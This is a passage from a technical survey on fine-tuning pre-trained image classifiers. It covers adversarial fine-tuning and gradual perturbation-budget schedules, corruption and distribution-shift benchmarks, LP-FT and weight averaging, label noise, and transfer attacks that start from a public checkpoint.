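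They set $\lambda$ to 500. They report a Lipschitz value of 32.9 for features trained on Alphabet itself. If $\lambda$ multiplied that value directly, the penalty would add over 16,000 to a cross-entropy loss of a few units. Their code probably scales the two terms differently, so anyone who tries the method should choose their own $\lambda$ using validation data.

### Adversarial pre-training at 8/255

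In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) gave the first strong evidence at a conventional perturbation budget. They adversarially trained a wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on adversarially perturbed CIFAR images for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 100 epochs for training from scratch. They tested the classifiers against 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

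| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, while clean accuracy barely changed. The from-scratch figures for CIFAR-10 match those of Mądry and colleagues to the decimal, so Hendrycks and colleagues may have reused them instead of repeating the training. If so, some of the gain on CIFAR-10 could come from a better training recipe.

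Tuning only the final layer on attacked images gave robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than adversarially training the whole network from scratch. The gain seems to depend little on having similar classes in the pre-training data, since the robust accuracy of a smaller network fell by only about one point when Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10. Neither ordinary pre-training nor pre-training against attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class gave substantial robustness.

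Later results improved mostly in clean accuracy. In 2024, a larger network fine-tuned from a robust checkpoint reached 94.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on CIFAR-100, which is 7 and 17 points higher than in 2019. Its robust accuracies of 60.9% and 37.4% are only about 4 points higher, and they were measured with a weaker, ten-step attack. Under AutoAttack, they fell to 56.3% and 32.7%.

### Why the final layer's starting weights matter

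Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported those later figures in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They first tested whether adversarial fine-tuning can make up for an ordinary checkpoint. They trained ViT-Base and Swin-Base (a transformer that compares patches within small windows) on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, using seven-step PGD at 8/255. They tried full fine-tuning, linear probing, Adapter, LoRA, bias-only training and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable inputs to every layer.

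The robust checkpoint gave higher robust accuracy in every case. From the ordinary checkpoint, no parameter-efficient method exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Full fine-tuning did best because it can change the features that the attack exploits. Starting from CLIP, a much larger model trained to match images with captions, did not help.

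To measure how much robustness each method inherits from the robust checkpoint, they also fine-tuned the checkpoint on clean images. With full fine-tuning of Swin on Caltech-256, about 99% of the final robust accuracy came from the adversarial fine-tuning. With linear probing, 87% came from the checkpoint. So although clean full fine-tuning from a robust checkpoint had done very well against perturbations of half a grey level, here it left almost no robustness at 8/255.

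This led to a two-stage method, robust linear initialization. The developer first trains only the new final layer on attacked images, then uses its weights as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of more of the network. Starting from a random final layer would instead send arbitrary gradients into the backbone, which can damage robust features before the layer has learned anything. The table gives clean and ten-step PGD accuracy at 8/255 for Swin-Base fine-tuned from the robust checkpoint.

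| Dataset | Final layer only | Full fine-tuning, random final layer | Full fine-tuning, trained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
| CUB-200 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55 / 45.45 | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.57 |

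The average gain in robust accuracy is 6.2 points, but only 2.6 without Stanford Dogs. On that dataset, the fully fine-tuned model is nearly indistinguishable from the linear probe it started from. Their clean accuracies match to two decimals, as do their accuracies under AutoAttack (30.9% for a budget of 8/255 and 73.5% for 4/255). Hua and colleagues kept the epoch with the best validation result, which on this dataset was probably a very early one. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the checkpoint had already learned these breeds and further training could mainly do harm.

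The method adds an average of 3.88 points of clean accuracy and 2.44 points of robust accuracy across full fine-tuning, Adapter, LoRA and bias-only training (one of the paper's captions swaps the two figures). On CUB-200, however, it lowered the robust accuracy of the three parameter-efficient methods by 1.5 to 4.2 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* found that LoRA is less robust than updating all the weights. In these experiments, LoRA with a random final layer was slightly less robust than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, but more robust on Caltech-256 and far more robust on Stanford Dogs.

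An ordinary linear probe on clean images prepares the final layer with less computation. For full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 49.13% to 52.85%, more than half of the full improvement to 55.42%. On CIFAR-10, it gave almost none of the corresponding improvement.

### Raising the budget gradually from ordinary weights

Many published networks have no robust version, so their users have to start from ordinary weights. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six ordinary checkpoints and five datasets: Aircraft, Caltech-256, Stanford Cars, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. They updated all the weights for 50 epochs. For the attack, they used AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

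Adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget often failed to learn the task, a problem called suboptimal transfer. For ViT and Swin, a budget of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. In the worst cases, clean accuracy stayed below 5%. The 40.28% clean accuracy that Zhang and colleagues got from adversarial fine-tuning on Pets looks like an earlier instance of this problem.

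The failures coincided with a delay before learning began. Ordinary fine-tuning raises validation accuracy from the first epoch. With a fixed budget of 4/255, validation accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. The learning rate may be part of the reason. It followed a cosine curve towards zero and, ignoring a short warm-up, would have fallen to about a third of its maximum by epoch 30, so a network that started learning then had little time left and could take only small steps. Training for longer would test this explanation.

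Ngnawé and colleagues avoid the delay by letting the network learn the task first. With $\varepsilon_g$ for the target budget, the training budget in epoch $t$ is $\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2,\end{cases}$$

and $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ out of 50 epochs. For a target of 4/255, the budget is zero in epoch 10, $\tfrac{8}{25}\times 4/255 \approx 1.3/255$ in epoch 20, and 4/255 from epoch 37 on. They chose both constants from the behaviour of Swin on Aircraft, the most severe failure, and used them everywhere.

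The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255 for this schedule, a fixed budget, and a fixed budget starting from a robust checkpoint. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary checkpoint, fixed | Ordinary checkpoint, gradual | Robust checkpoint, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Aircraft | 8.40 / 2.90 | 53.10 / 11.10 | 63.10 / 41.80 |
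| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.47 / 40.02 | 76.55 / 34.74 | 71.25 / 48.83 |
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70 / 4.80 | 73.80 / 32.00 | 74.00 / 56.50 |
| ConvNeXt, Aircraft | 7.60 / 4.50 | 78.40 / 38.00 | 78.30 / 62.00 |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech-256 | 83.27 / 61.54 | 89.41 / 61.45 | 85.20 / 67.11 |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 69.60 / 43.20 | 88.90 / 57.70 | 86.10 / 68.40 |

The gradual schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. On Aircraft and Cars, it succeeded where the fixed budget had failed. Where the fixed budget already worked, the schedule mostly raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, and the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations. At 8/255, where a fixed budget fails far more often, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 28 of 30. Retesting four of the gradually trained Swin models with AutoAttack lowered their robust accuracy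 by at most 1.2 points.

Their claim of consistent improvement rests on expected robustness, the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets up to the target. This is similar to the measure $R$ of Kunhardt and colleagues, but is not divided by clean accuracy. If accuracy falls linearly as the budget grows, expected robustness is the mean of clean and robust accuracy, so a gain in clean accuracy can outweigh a loss under the full attack. For ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs, the schedule raised expected robustness from 37.73% to 41.11% although robust accuracy fell from 19.80% to 15.94%. The measure suits perturbations of random strength better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker who may change the image by 4/255 has no reason to use less.

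Both groups find that adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights with a fixed budget is unreliable. In every row of the table, the robust checkpoint gives the highest robust accuracy, about 6 to 31 points above the gradual schedule. But Hua and colleagues' claim that a robust checkpoint is a necessity is too strong, given the results with the gradual schedule. A ConvNeXt trained like CLIP on about two billion captioned images reached only 2.80% clean accuracy on Cars with a fixed budget. With the gradual schedule, it reached 90.90% clean and 74.10% robust accuracy, both higher than the robust ConvNeXt in the table. The poor results that Hua and colleagues obtained from CLIP may therefore be due in large part to the fixed budget.

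The timing of the increase matters as much as the delay. For Swin on Cars at 4/255, a jump from zero to the full budget at epoch 12 left the model with 1.9% clean accuracy. A linear increase over all 50 epochs gave 82.3% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, close to the standard schedule's 84.7% and 43.2%. Starting the increase at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 gave 81.1% and 48.6%, so a builder who values robustness more can gain over 5 points of robust accuracy over the standard schedule by changing the start and end epochs.

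The fixed budget worked on Imagenette. At 4/255, Swin reached 97.15% clean and 85.07% robust accuracy with the fixed budget, and 98.62% and 85.48% with the schedule. At 8/255, the schedule had a small advantage, with 97.50% and 69.08% against 94.19% and 66.17%. These figures are very high for adversarial training, but the checkpoint had already been trained on the ten classes and, unless the split was a special one, on most of the test images. Similar accuracy should therefore not be expected on unfamiliar photographs.

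### Does robustness transfer, or only accuracy?

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training works better when it starts from a pre-trained network. *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2024) compares supervised and self-supervised pre-training on 12 target tasks. It concludes that transfer learning improves robustness by raising clean accuracy, and that robustness does not pass directly from the source task to the target task.

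Some of the evidence fits the explanation that robust accuracy rises because clean accuracy does. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so every gain in clean accuracy gives it room to rise. Averaged over the six ordinary checkpoints of Ngnawé and colleagues, the gradual schedule raised robust accuracy on Aircraft from 3.5% to 29.8%. But the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from 54% to 43%, so the whole improvement came from higher clean accuracy. That share also fell at least slightly on the other four datasets.

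The claim fails when the checkpoint itself is robust. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial pre-training changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but changed robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. In a more recent test with ConvNeXt on Aircraft, the ordinary checkpoint with the gradual schedule reached 78.40% clean and 38.00% robust accuracy, while the robust checkpoint with a fixed budget reached 78.30% and 62.00%. The different schedules may explain some of the gap in robust accuracy, since the gradual schedule lowered the robust checkpoint's figure to 49.70%. With both checkpoints on that schedule, the robust one was still 11.7 points ahead, with only 1.8 points more clean accuracy.

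Training only a final layer on a frozen backbone gives more direct evidence that stability carries over from ImageNet. The final layer cannot make unstable features stable, so the 46.6% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 depends on stability the backbone acquired on ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues found a strong rank correlation between networks' vulnerability on ImageNet and their vulnerability after linear probing, which supports the same conclusion, though their networks had no adversarial training.

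Vaishnavi and colleagues also extend their conclusion to certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain this guarantee, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a counterexample, an ImageNet network pre-trained on a mixture of clean and noisy images. It kept strong certified robustness after fine-tuning on clean images alone, which does not train a network to tolerate noise.

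Both mechanisms therefore seem to operate. A good ordinary checkpoint helps mostly by improving clean accuracy, and a checkpoint with robust features helps further. Comparisons at equal clean accuracy suggest that a robust checkpoint is worth looking for.

### Steps and costs

For MNIST, the baseline is the network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained from scratch, which kept close to 90% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. No result above shows that an ImageNet checkpoint helps at a budget this large, and enlarging the digits to 224 pixels makes every attack step take far more computation. For photographs, the following order avoids most wasted runs.

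1. Fix the norm and the budget, then look for a robust checkpoint of the chosen architecture. If there is one, fine-tune it on clean images as a cheap first candidate and attack the result at the full budget.
2. Compare a clean linear probe with clean full fine-tuning. Over 51 models on five datasets, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how well the clean probe did relative to full fine-tuning and how well the adversarial probe did in the same comparison. If the two clean accuracies are close, training only the final layer on attacked images may be enough.
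3. Otherwise, use that trained layer as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights, with a fixed budget. Keep the linear probe as a candidate too, since later training may not improve on it.
4. With an ordinary checkpoint, update all the weights, train without attacks for the first quarter of the epochs, and raise the budget to its target by about three quarters. An automatic variant starts the rise when validation accuracy has stopped improving by more than 2% for five epochs, and continues it to the end of training. It gave slightly lower robust accuracy than the standard schedule, but still prevented the failures.
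5. Judge the candidates by clean and robust accuracy on validation images, and run AutoAttack on the best ones. Ten-step PGD gave the Stanford Dogs model of Hua and colleagues 45.57% at 8/255, nearly 15 points more than AutoAttack did.

With seven attack steps, adversarial fine-tuning takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of epochs. The gradual schedule saves roughly a fifth of that computation if the code skips the attack while the perturbation budget is zero. Preparing the final layer with adversarial training adds another training run.

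Ngnawé and colleagues needed between 15 minutes and an hour to fine-tune each model on four H100 graphics processors. Testing a model at perturbation budgets up to 16/255 took five minutes or less with their ten-step attack, but at least four hours with AutoAttack, and a day or more for the slowest networks. Running AutoAttack only at the target budget avoids most of this time. Certification by randomized smoothing is also slow, because it needs many noisy copies of every image. *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* describes a method that updates only some of the weights and reuses the verification results from pre-training. This makes certifying the new classifier up to 70–80% faster, with a slight loss of certified accuracy.

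## Testing on corrupted, shifted and mislabelled data

Testing a classifier on non-adversarial changes, such as blur or a switch from photographs to drawings, takes much less computation than running an attack. It requires only different test images and one pass of each through the network. The fine-tuned and from-scratch models should be tested on the same images.

### Building the test sets

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, summarise the results with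 two numbers:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} P_c, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $P_c$ is the accuracy under corruption $c$. The performance drop is $1-\mathrm{rPC}$. Like the decline ratio, it belongs beside the plain accuracies. The ImageNet ResNet-50 from PyTorch's torchvision library scores 80.3% on clean images and 46.6% on ImageNet-C, a drop of 42%, according to Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same images with strong augmentation scores 79.2% and 56.0%, a drop of 29%.

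ImageNet-C already contains 75 corrupted copies of each of the 500 test images in Imagenette's clean split, or 37,500 images, because those test images come from ImageNet's validation set. For other photographs, Yamada and Otani used imagecorruptions, a public Python library that applies the same 15 corruptions. The images should be about 224 pixels wide when they are corrupted, because the library sets blur widths in pixels and the same blur destroys more of a smaller picture. Training augmentation also affects the score. One ImageNet-21k checkpoint scored 66.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with 63.0% for a model pre-trained on two billion images, and Hwang and colleagues attributed its higher score to augmentation that already included brightness and contrast changes.

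MNIST-C is the corresponding suite for digits, with its own 15 corruptions, including shear, rotation, stripes and fog. Its images are enlarged in the same way as the clean digits.

Newly collected images test robustness to differences that synthetic corruptions don't produce. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-R tests changes in style, with 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white drawings per class, or 500 for the ten classes in Imagenette. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it is a poor basis for comparing a ResNet-50 with another architecture. An MNIST classifier can be tested on the USPS digits.

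### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Pre-training usually helps on such images, but full fine-tuning can lose part of the benefit. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the loss with a network of two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ is the pre-trained backbone and $v$ is the new final layer. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$, the squared loss and its gradient for the backbone are

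$$L = \|XB^\top v - Y\|^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input. Then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient does not change $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data cover. The final layer learns to fit these changed features, so it no longer fits the partly unchanged features of a shifted image. Starting with a random final layer makes this worse, because its large initial errors change the backbone considerably while the layer is still learning.

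For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, the pre-trained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$. The correct output is twice the feature, so linear probing finds the multiplier 2 and is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning from a multiplier of zero, in very small steps, raises the multiplier and the feature's weight on $x_1$ together until their product is 2. Training stops at a multiplier of 1.25 and a weight of 1.60, so the model computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. This fits the training data exactly, but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the input $(0, 1)$. If fine-tuning starts from the multiplier 2, the training error is already zero and nothing changes.

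Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error for shifted data, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right), \quad \varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the shifted inputs and $\sigma_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue. The cosine measures how strongly the $k$ pre-trained features respond to directions missing from the training data, $w_\star$ holds the weights of the correct rule, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the pre-trained features and ideal ones. $\varphi$ compares the starting final layer $v_0$ with the ideal one, $v_\star$. It is large when $v_0$ is random or zero, and it vanishes when $v_0$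 equals $v_\star$. The bound is uninformative when the pre-trained features are poor, because $\epsilon$ is then large.

### Training the final layer first

The remedy, LP-FT, is to train the final layer alone, then all the weights. Kumar and colleagues compared it with linear probing and full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts. Their checkpoints came from self-supervised training or from CLIP, not from training on ImageNet labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted images. Living-17 has 17 animal categories, with different species or breeds in the training and test sets.

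| Training images | Shifted test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (new, very similar photographs) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17 | Other species or breeds | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
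| Average of all ten shifts | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On test images similar to the training images, average accuracy was 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. Under shift, both full fine-tuning and linear probing did better than training from scratch, so only part of the benefit of pre-training was lost.

Three of the ten tests (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) account for most of linear probing's seven-point lead under shift. The lead averages about one point on the other seven, although linear probing still did better on five of them. Li and colleagues found the opposite order on DomainNet, but they used the full dataset rather than the version used here, which has only about 20,000 training images. Linear probing is therefore not reliably the safer choice, but LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on all ten shifts.

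Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on the shifted test images even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using those images, which a builder could not do. Linear probing reached 67.1%, which agrees with the bound. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%, so in a deep network they change nearly as much as those of familiar images. LP-FT moved the features by 0.0011 and 0.0009 respectively.

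Such small movements can also be a drawback. Ren, Guo and colleagues point out in *How to Prepare your Task-head for Finetuning* that a final layer trained to convergence sends almost no gradient into the backbone, which then hardly adapts to the new task. This may be why LP-FT reached 51.8% on familiar regions in the satellite images, while full fine-tuning reached 56.5%. When the new images differ greatly from ImageNet photographs, as MNIST digits do, it is worth trying a shorter first stage as well.

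### Larger pre-training sets and averaged weights

Hwang and colleagues measured how much robustness a checkpoint keeps, using a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It consists of eight variants of ImageNet: V2, A, R, Sketch, ObjectNet, C, and two sets of validation images that software turned into cartoons and drawings. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on one variant for ten epochs and tested it on the other seven. With $A_i^{(j)}$ for the accuracy on variant $j$ after fine-tuning on variant $i$, the robustness improvement is

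$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\big),$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all eight choices of $i$. The checkpoints include ResNets and vision transformers. Some learned only from ImageNet, while others first learned to match web images with captions, up to two billion of them in the LAION-2B collection, and then trained on ImageNet-1k.

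The table gives the score in percentage points. EWC and LwF come from research on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. EWC penalises changes to weights that were important for the old tasks, and LwF penalises changes in the network's outputs.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −5.2 | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
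| Linear probing | −11.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | −5.1 | 2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| EWC | −8.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −12.5 |
| LwF | −5.8 | 3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | −0.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 | −17.9 |

The LAION-2B model began with the highest average accuracy on the eight variants, 61.5%, and fell to 23.4% after full fine-tuning. The ImageNet-1k transformer rose from 42.7% to 44.0%.

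Much of this collapse comes from the training settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points and still fitted the fine-tuning data. That leaves it near 57%, well above the ImageNet-1k transformer, which stayed within three points of its starting accuracy. The models pre-trained on web images still lost the most, but the result supports tuning the optimizer more than it supports avoiding large pre-training sets.

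The ImageNet-1k ResNet-50 is closest to the classifiers in the earlier sections. The change in its average accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.8 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R to a loss of 22.4 points after fine-tuning on the drawings. These averages include ImageNet-C, where its accuracy started at 46.6%, but they do not show the change on ImageNet-C separately. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C raised average accuracy on the other seven variants by 2.4 points. Some of that gain probably comes from repeated pictures, since the cartoons, the drawings and ImageNet-C all derive from the same validation images. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet-C, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 98.2% on the cartoons but fell from 75.7% to 51.0% on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2.

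Linear probing surprisingly hurt the ResNet-50 more than full fine-tuning did, with losses of 37.0 points after training on sketches and 35.2 after training on drawings. Batch normalization is a likely cause. If the frozen backbone stayed in training mode, its running averages would have shifted towards line drawings and altered its features for photographs. The vision transformers have no batch normalization, and their linear probes lost little.

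Averaging weights helped every model in the table. WiSE-FT combines the checkpoint with the fine-tuned network:

$$W = \alpha W_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha) W_{\text{FT}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, WiSE-FT turned the ResNet-50's loss of 5.2 points into a gain of 1.2. The model soup, which averages the pre-trained checkpoint with the fully fine-tuned, EWC and LwF networks, did best for the ImageNet transformers. For the LAION-2B model, WiSE-FT lost only 2.4 points with $\alpha = 0.9$, but Hwang and colleagues found that value by searching on the test results. Averaged networks also fit the new data less closely. The ResNet-50's training accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 98.6% to 73.7%, though some of the lost accuracy may have been memorisation.

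The checkpoint has no final layer that matches a new set of classes, so a builder can train a linear probe first, continue to full fine-tuning, and average those two networks. The builder should use validation images to choose the averaging weight $\alpha$. ImageNet-RIB scores measure only how well a network retains ImageNet's own classes, so a new classifier still needs a test on corrupted images from its own task.

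### Robustness trained on ImageNet may not carry over

Choosing a checkpoint that already withstands corruption might avoid these problems. Yamada and Otani compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two trained on artificially altered ImageNet images, one using ANT and the other DeepAug+AugMix. They also tested Swin-T, a transformer of similar size without special robustness training. They transferred the networks to object detection on COCO, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel) on ADE20K, and CIFAR-10 classification. The table gives the percentage drop in performance for detection and then segmentation, with frozen backbones.

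| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 / 49.0 | 44.0 / 29.4 | 21.2 / 17.0 | 17.6 / 25.7 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 / 17.8 | 39.3 / 23.4 | 17.7 / 13.0 | 16.2 / 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAug+AugMix | 16.4 / 20.1 | 29.3 / 19.5 | 15.5 / 13.0 | 11.3 / 19.1 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 / 13.6 | 38.2 / 23.5 | 17.9 / 16.4 | 10.1 / 14.3 |

With a frozen backbone, robustness to corruption carries over to detection and segmentation. After full fine-tuning, the two specially trained ResNets still lost less performance under corruption than the ordinary one on these tasks. Swin-T lost the least, even though DeepAug+AugMix had been the most robust on ImageNet-C.

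On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning removed the advantage, and the ordinary ResNet-50 had the smallest drop. Yamada and Otani also conclude that adversarially trained ImageNet networks do not transfer robustness to new tasks. A checkpoint's ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence of the fine-tuned model's robustness, since CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three tasks that resembles MNIST or Imagenette classification.

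Yamada and Otani attribute Swin-T's result to its architecture, which fine-tuning cannot erase. They may be right, but Swin's usual training recipe includes strong augmentation, so the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Larger Swin models generally lost less, but the largest lost more than the middle one on detection and segmentation when both had trained only on ImageNet-1k.

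### Wrong training labels

Pre-training also affects how much mislabelled training images harm a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose adversarial pre-training raised robustness on CIFAR, replaced each training label, with probability $s$, by a class drawn at random from all $K$ classes. Some draws return the correct class, so the share of wrong labels is $s(1-1/K)$, or 54% on CIFAR-10 at $s = 0.6$. They trained networks at 11 values of $s$ from 0 to 1, measured the error on correctly labelled test images, and computed the area under the error curve. A smaller area is better, but it cannot reach zero without extra information, because at $s = 1$ the labels are useless and the error on CIFAR-10 is about 90%, which alone adds 4.5 points to the area.

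| Dataset and starting weights | No correction | Forward correction | Gold loss correction, 5% verified labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 |

Forward correction uses the noisy labels to estimate how often each class is labelled as another, while gold loss correction estimates this with a small set of verified labels. Pre-training without any correction did better than forward correction on a network trained from scratch, and on CIFAR-100 adding forward correction to a pre-trained network made it worse. The gain from pre-training does not depend on having seen similar objects. After Hendrycks and colleagues removed the classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data, the area under the error curve was 14.5.

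Short training explains at least part of this. A network first learns patterns that many images share. Random wrong labels follow no such pattern, so the network can fit them only by memorising the images one by one, which takes many more passes and larger changes to the weights. In an example with $s = 0.6$, a network trained from scratch eventually memorised the wrong labels, and its test error rose. A pre-trained network starts with useful features, so its training can stop before that point. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and trained from scratch for 100 epochs at an initial rate of 0.1.

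Because of this difference, the table shows the combined effect of pre-trained weights and a short, gentle schedule. Hendrycks and colleagues show that longer training from scratch does not close the gap, but a from-scratch network stopped at its best point would be a more informative control. Real labelling errors also tend to confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and a network can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule. A practical safeguard is to check a few hundred labels by hand, keep those images out of training, and stop fine-tuning when accuracy on them peaks.

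## Attacks prepared on the public pre-trained network

PGD requires a classifier's weights, and attacks that don't use gradients require its outputs on many altered images. A company can keep its weights secret and limit how many images a user may submit. But if it built the classifier from a public checkpoint, an attacker can download that checkpoint, compute perturbations on it and try them on the finished classifier. The attacker doesn't need the company's training images, class labels or fine-tuned weights.

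*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Bolun Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studies this threat for classifiers that keep some of the checkpoint's layers frozen. It assumes the attacker knows the checkpoint and the frozen layers, and may submit as few as one image. Hiding the checkpoint's name is weak protection, because official tutorials often recommend a particular checkpoint. The paper also describes how to identify the checkpoint from a few extra queries (images submitted to see the answer).

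### Why secret final layers do not prevent it

Let $f_0$ be the public backbone and $g$ the secret layers trained on top of it. Suppose an attacker changes an image $x$ until its features equal those of another image $x_t$. Then

$$f_0(x+\delta) = f_0(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; g(f_0(x+\delta)) = g(f_0(x_t)).$$

This holds for every $g$, because the secret layers receive only the features. If the company froze only the early layers, the same argument applies to the output of the last frozen layer.

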